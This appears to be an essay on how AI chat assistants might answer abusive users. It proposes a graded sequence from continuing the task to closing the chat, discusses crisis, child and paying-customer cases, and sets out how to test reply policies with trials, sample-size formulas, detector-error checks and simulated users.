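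Anthropic's announcement contains no figures on how often Claude ends chats or on what users do next, so it cannot show whether ending a chat reduces abuse. Research on banned social-media accounts is a poor substitute. According to Yildirim and colleagues, some studies found that bans reduced hate speech on a platform, but researchers rarely track the banned users, some of whom may have moved to more radical sites. An abusive chatbot user can switch to a competitor just as easily.

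The option to edit an earlier message might do some good, because rewriting an insult reopens the conversation from that point. This gives users a practical reason to take the insult back, especially if they have lost an hour's work on a program. On Twitter, few people deleted a hateful tweet after a stranger objected, and doing so brought them no practical benefit.

### From continuing to closing

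A designer can rank the possible responses by severity and use the mildest one that fits. The sequence below is a proposal based on evidence about the separate steps and on the graded scheme of Lange and colleagues.

| Step | Trigger | Sample wording | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the task | The message contains a complaint, an error report or a request, with or without a mild insult | "The second fix missed an empty file. This version checks for that first. Does it run on your data?" | May remove the cause of the anger | Lets the insult pass |
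| Short boundary | A threat, sexual comment or slur, or insults that continue after a real correction | "Please leave out the threats. The loop still stops one row early, and this version corrects that." | States the limit while the work goes on | May start an argument about tone |
| Conditional pause | Several messages in a row contain nothing but abuse | "You're free to tell me the code is bad, but I'll close this chat if the threats continue. To carry on, paste the latest error message." | Gives fair warning and an easy way back | The work stops and the program still crashes |
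| Ending | The abuse continues after the warning, and nothing suggests that anyone is in danger | "I'm closing this chat because the threats continued. You can start a new one if you want to go on with the program." | Stops the abuse in this chat and makes the warning true | The user loses the thread of the work and may leave for good |

The assistant should go back to the first step as soon as the user sends something it can work with. For example, "It still crashes on line 12, you moron" contains a line number, which is more useful to both sides than a discussion of the word "moron". If the insults continue, the assistant can repeat the boundary occasionally, but a reminder in every reply would soon become the main topic.

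After a pause, a user should be able to resume the conversation by taking a step in the task, such as pasting an error message, without having to apologize. An assistant that demanded an apology would seldom get one, judging by how users responded to counter-speech in the trial by Gennaro and colleagues.

The assistant also needs to tell the user only once how to return to a normal conversation. In the Fable 5 prompt, Anthropic told Claude to avoid repeating that it is willing to keep talking. Anthropic meant this rule to keep users from relying too much on Claude, but it also suits abusive exchanges, because an assistant starts to sound submissive if it keeps offering help to someone who answers each offer with a threat.

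The last message in the table mentions a new chat, so it isn't a hard disengagement, even though the service does close the conversation. The message also gives the reason for the closure. A user who doesn't know why a chat ended can't avoid the same result next time, and may assume that the service broke down.

A company should be wary of letting a simple detector decide when to close a chat. If a word list like the one Zeng and colleagues used closed chats automatically, most closures would be mistakes, and they would harm novelists more than harassers. The assistant can at least read the whole conversation before deciding.

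Suspending an account needs stronger grounds than closing a chat, because the user also loses access to all their other work. Yildirim and colleagues mention mistaken suspensions as one of their two main reservations about warnings from Twitter. A provider could reserve suspension for people who make serious threats in one chat after another, have an employee check the record first, and allow an appeal, as Twitter did.

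### A user in crisis who swears

Suppose the coding user writes that the assistant is fucking useless, that the program was their last chance to keep their job, and that there is no point in being alive. A detector would easily find the insult, but the assistant should ignore it, leave the program for later and respond to the last part of the message, for example with "I'm worried by what you said about being alive. I can help you find someone to talk to now, and the program can wait."

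In its prompt, Anthropic similarly instructs Claude to put the person's wellbeing before the task, express concern directly, and offer resources without running through a list of safety questions. Swearing doesn't count against the user either, and Claude may swear a little with people who swear a lot.

None of the later steps in the sequence applies when a user mentions suicide, because a pause or a closed chat would cut off somebody who may have nobody else to talk to at that hour. Some users will work out that mentioning suicide keeps a chat open and use it to go on abusing the assistant. A provider should accept that extra abuse, since closing the chat on someone who is suicidal could lead to their death.

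### A paying customer with a fair complaint

A customer who pays for a coding assistant and has received four broken fixes is entitled to be angry. As long as the customer still explains in each message what is wrong with the program, the assistant has no good reason to go beyond the first two steps. A pause would be hard to defend, because the company would be withholding help that the customer has paid for and not yet received.

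This customer needs a way to complain to someone who can act on it. Anthropic suggests that Claude tell unhappy users about the thumbs-down button, which sends Anthropic feedback. That is better than nothing, but it won't repair the program or return any money. If the company has a support team, the assistant should give the team's address and a short list of what it has tried, so that the customer doesn't have to start again.

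Paying doesn't entitle a customer to make threats or sexual comments. The assistant can set the same boundary for this customer as for anyone else, but it should be slower to stop work.

### A child

Children try out rude words on chatbots, often to see what happens. An assistant usually can't be sure of a user's age. Anthropic's rule is that if Claude suspects it is talking with a minor, it should keep the conversation friendly and suitable for a young person. If a child calls a homework helper stupid, the helper might reply, "Let's leave that word out. Do you want a hint for question 4?"

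Lange and colleagues' concern that unanswered abuse may come to seem normal applies more strongly to a child, who is still learning how to treat people. That is a reason to use the short boundary earlier than with an adult and to avoid closing the chat, because a child may find the sudden ending funny or frightening, and loses the homework help either way. If the abuse continues, a service designed for children could alert a parent or teacher, provided it has told the child beforehand that it does so.

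### A user who wants to be thrown out

Once people know that a chatbot can end a conversation, some will try to make it do so. A reporter tried this for The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* when the feature was new, and Claude kept chatting. A single attempt doesn't show how hard it is to provoke an ending, but it suggests that the threshold was high, as Anthropic intended.

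A user like this sees the end of the chat as a prize and a warning as progress towards it. Raising the threshold for ending a chat makes the prize more valuable, and lowering it would harm people who are only frustrated. The simplest solution is to let anyone end a chat by asking politely, which gives users little reason to be proud of getting the same result through rudeness. Anthropic's rules allow Claude to end a chat when the user asks, and Fable 5.1 told Willison that it would first check that the user understood that the chat could not continue.

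If the user continues the abuse, the assistant can follow the usual sequence in short, calm replies and end the chat when the conditions are met. It shouldn't add a parting remark. People would share screenshots of a witty one, which would encourage others to abuse the assistant.

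## Testing whether a reply policy reduces hostility

The sequence from continuing a conversation to closing it is based on evidence from different products and users, so a company that adopts it should test it on its own users. For example, the company behind the coding assistant could test whether the assistant should object to a first insult or only correct the code.

### A trial for one product

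The company randomly assigns each account to one of two groups. When a user first insults the assistant, both groups get a correction that ends with the same question, and one group also reads "please leave out the insults". Nothing else should differ, but a model told to object might also write different code, so the software should get the correction from the model first and then add the sentence. Because the extra sentence also makes the reply longer, a third group could read a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "I left the rest of the program as it was", to show whether length matters.

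The company should assign a reply policy to each account rather than each conversation, because users return. Li and colleagues chose a kind of reply for each conversation, so a returning Alexa customer could get a different one, and nobody could attribute a later change in that customer's behaviour to either reply. Each user should enter the trial once, at their first offence and before seeing either reply, and their later offences should count as outcomes.

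Both groups should know from the start that they are talking to an AI, because replies from human-looking accounts would repeat the main weakness of the counter-speech trials. A company with human support staff could also randomly assign some customers to an employee, who reads the same reply, approves it and sends it under their own name. This would compare a human speaker with a disclosed AI without deceiving anyone.

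The company needs to measure what the user does next (sends a hostile message, a civil one or nothing) and whether the program finally runs. It also needs to track how often the user returns over the next month and how many of those sessions contain abuse. It should name one of these three as the main outcome in advance. Bär and colleagues ran 18 main tests, which made their four significant results hard to interpret.

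Designers who want the assistant to object to abuse on principle need to know only that objecting does little harm, so they should decide before the trial how large an increase in hostility they would accept. A result of "no significant difference" isn't enough if the confidence interval includes a larger increase.

### When users leave

A reply can seem to reduce hostility by driving people away. Imagine that two bots each reply to 100 users who have just offended.

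| | Bot A | Bot B |
|---|---|---|
| Left at once | 40 | 10 |
| Stayed and did not re-offend | 30 | 50 |
| Stayed and re-offended | 30 | 40 |
| Re-offence among all 100 | 30% | 40% |
| Re-offence among those who stayed | 50% | 44% |

Bot A looks better than bot B when all offenders are compared, but worse when only those who stayed are compared. The first comparison counts every departure as a success. In the second, the 60 people who stayed with bot A may differ from the 90 who stayed with bot B, even though random assignment made the original groups alike.

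Suppose that everyone who stays with bot A would also have stayed with bot B. Bot B then kept 30 people whom bot A would have lost, and the table doesn't show how many of them re-offended. If all 30 did, only 10 of bot B's other 60 users re-offended (17%), and bot B is far better than bot A for people who would stay with either. If none of the 30 did, 40 of the other 60 re-offended (67%), and bot B is worse for those people.

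No single percentage solves this, so the company should report all three rows of counts. It should also separate users who left with a working program from those who gave up. Tracking accounts over the following month also helps, since someone who closes the chat in anger may return the next day and continue the abuse.

### How many users the trial needs

For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the number of independent observations needed in each:

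$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates the company hopes to distinguish. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

On Alexa, 46.6% of users re-offended after avoidance with a redirect and 43.2% after empathy with a redirect. Separating these rates takes

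$$n = \frac{7.85 \times (0.249 + 0.245)}{0.034^2} \approx 3{,}350$$

conversations per group. Li and colleagues had about 1,800 in each, which gave them only slightly better than even odds of detecting a real difference of that size.

Finding enough rude users may be hard, since users were rude in only 0.9% of the Claude.ai conversations that Shao and colleagues analysed. At that rate, a company would need roughly 745,000 conversations to collect 6,700 rude ones, and more if each user can enter the test only once. A large provider could collect these quickly, but a small company may never have enough and should test only for large differences.

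Comparing rates near zero can take fewer observations, because such rates vary less by chance. In Zeng and colleagues' data, hostility followed 3.16% of replies with an apology and 1.66% of the others. Detecting that difference takes about 1,640 independent turns per group. But if the true effect of an apology is closer to the adjusted odds ratio of 1.25, the rates would be about 2.07% and 1.66%, and the trial would need about 17,400 independent turns per group.

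Turns from the same user aren't independent either. Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of a hostile message were 26.6 times as high when the user's previous message had been hostile. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of turns per user and ρ measures how similar one user's turns are. With three turns per user and an illustrative ρ of 0.3, the required sample rises from 1,640 turns to about 2,620. Counting only the first message after each user's first offence avoids the problem.

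### When the detector makes mistakes

A company with thousands of conversations will probably use software to count hostile messages. Li and colleagues used one detector to trigger replies and another to measure the outcome. The first caught 64.4% of overtly offensive remarks, and 91.7% of the remarks it flagged were offensive. Its misses kept some offenders out of the experiment but could not bias the comparison between replies, because they happened before the bot chose a reply. The second caught every offensive remark in the researchers' check, but about one in six of the remarks it flagged was not offensive.

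If a scoring detector makes the same errors in both groups, it shrinks the difference:

$$\text{measured difference} = (s - f) \times \text{true difference}$$

where *s* is the share of hostile messages it flags and *f* is the share of civil messages it flags by mistake. Suppose the true rates are 10% and 8%, and the detector flags 70% of hostile messages and 1% of civil ones. The company would see 7.9% and 6.5%. Because the gap is smaller, the trial would need about 5,500 users per group instead of 3,200, but the better reply would still tend to look better.

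A more serious problem arises when a reply changes how users express hostility. Imagine that 10% of users in both groups are hostile in their next message. The hostile users who got only a correction mostly swear, and the detector catches 80% of their messages. Those who also got an objection switch to sarcasm ("Oh, so sorry, your highness"), and the detector catches 50%. The company would measure hostility rates of 8% and 5% and conclude that objecting had cut hostility by more than a third, when objecting had only made the hostility harder to detect. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because the reply caused the change in wording.

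The error can also make a reply look worse than it is. Zeng and colleagues' word list counts "stop apologising" as hostile, so it would be biased against any reply with an apology.

The best safeguard is to have people read a random sample of messages from each group, including messages the detector didn't flag. The readers need to see the conversation to recognise sarcasm, but the company can delete the sentence that differs between groups so that they usually can't tell which group they are reading. If the detector misses more hostility in one group, the company can correct each group's rate separately.

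Using a better language model as judge wouldn't remove the need for this check. In *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026), 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with either a good assistant or a deliberately bad one, then reported how they had felt at each turn. A language model's ratings of the same conversations correctly showed less frustration with the good assistant but exaggerated the difference. The model's frustration ratings correlated only weakly with people's own reports (0.17), and human onlookers' ratings did no better (0.12). The model's ratings correlated much more strongly with the onlookers' (0.49). Both seem to measure how a message reads, which is what a designer needs for the next message. But a company that wants to know whether users calmed down should ask some of them.

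### Language models as abusive users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to write the user's side of a conversation. It costs little, harms no customers and, unlike the fixed script that Guey and colleagues used, can react to the assistant's replies. But it may not react as an angry person would.

Simulated users are usually too polite. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played airline and shop customers in 165 tasks. The people were polite in 15.3% of their turns, and GPT-4o, as a simulator, in 49.0%. When things went wrong, people wrote lines such as "This is ridiculous", while simulators often suggested another approach. The customer-service agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Real customers may be angrier than these participants,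 who had no money at stake. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) also found that real users were often confrontational after a service failure, whereas simulators stayed polite and controlled.

Making a simulator ruder doesn't necessarily make it more realistic. When Zhou and colleagues told one model to behave more like the people they had observed, some features improved, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models given no examples of a user's posts wrote few toxic replies, while about 5% of real users' replies were toxic. Models given a user's posts tended to write replies more toxic than most of those posts.

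Simulators are also poor at imitating users who leave, which would ruin a test like the one with bots A and B. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Each conversation was stopped at several points, and a model wrote the customer's next message. Among customers who never bought anything, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Telling the model that it could lose interest brought its average closer to that of real customers but made the simulated buyers too reluctant. Refusing a sales pitch is different from abusing a chatbot, but a simulator with this fault would probably keep many of bot A's 40 leavers in the chat.

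There is less evidence about abuse itself. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real ones, but part of its real-user data came from a collection that excludes toxic conversations.

In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) built a simulated user that insults and threatens the assistant. Its chance of getting angry rises each time the assistant fails or seems slow. The simulator can test whether an assistant still finishes tasks under abuse, and several leading models did so less often than with cooperative users. It can't show which replies calm people, because once the simulated user has expressed anger, it stays cynical for the rest of the conversation, whatever the assistant says.

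### Realistic messages, wrong comparisons

Even a simulator that sounded exactly like an angry user could be wrong about how two replies compare. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) examined conversations in which an assistant had either challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A GPT-based simulator pushed back after 27.1% of both, so a company that relied on it might conclude that challenging users provokes no more pushback than endorsing their beliefs. Some other simulators did better. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back clearly more after challenges than after endorsements, as real users did, but its overall rate of pushback was about twice theirs.

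*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper problem with simulated users. The model fills in the user's unstated traits from the whole conversation, including the reply, whereas in a real trial the reply can't change who the user was beforehand. A stern objection may therefore lead the model to portray the kind of person who usually receives stern objections, and the company would then be comparing two kinds of user as well as two replies.

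As a check, Lin and colleagues propose asking the simulated user about something the reply could not have changed, such as how many years the coding assistant's user has been programming. If the answers differ between the groups, the simulated people differ too. In their tests, adding relevant details to each user's description often reduced the drift but did not reliably remove it.

Convincing transcripts from simulated users are weak evidence that a simulated comparison of reply policies is right. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this using an experiment on climate messages involving 59,508 people in 62 countries. Three language models, all now old, predicted individual answers about as well as simple regression did, but their errors about the messages' effects were roughly twice as large. The prompts that made individual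 answers most accurate usually made the estimated effects worse. Insults are a behavior, and errors were largest for behavior, as opposed to beliefs.

Some evidence supports using simulators. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulators with detailed user profiles could be a cheap and effective substitute for people in evaluating assistants. Meshi and colleagues trained simulators only on conversations with their good shopping assistant, but the simulators still expressed more frustration with the bad one, much as people had. A company that has run one trial with real users could test whether a simulator reproduces the difference between the two replies. Until a simulator passes such a test, it is better for finding plainly broken replies, such as a sarcastic answer or a threat to close a chat that the assistant can't close.

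### Experimenting on angry or distressed people

People who insult a chatbot haven't agreed to be research subjects, and the company still has duties to them when they are rude. Asking for consent just after an insult would change the behaviour under study. The company can instead tell all users in advance that it compares different replies, explain what it records and let them opt out. This approach is defensible only if the company would be willing to give any of the tested replies to all its users.

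That rule excludes insulting users back or deliberately giving them broken code. Meshi and colleagues did instruct their bad assistant to be unhelpful and confusing, but their participants, unlike a customer whose job depends on a program, had signed consent forms and were shopping as a paid task. Amazon's competition rules similarly barred Li and colleagues from testing the effects of withdrawing affection from offenders or telling them that their conversations weren't private.

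A user who mentions suicide or seems to be a child should not enter the trial. If such signs appear later, the assistant should immediately stop using the trial reply and respond to the person's needs. The company should still count that user in their original group, because removing them from the analysis could hide that one of the replies had upset people.

The people who check the detector will read private conversations, so the company should remove names and keep the sample small. Before the trial starts, the company should also appoint someone outside the product team who can stop it. That person should check early results for signs of distress and for users who left with their program still crashing, even if the number of hostile messages is falling.
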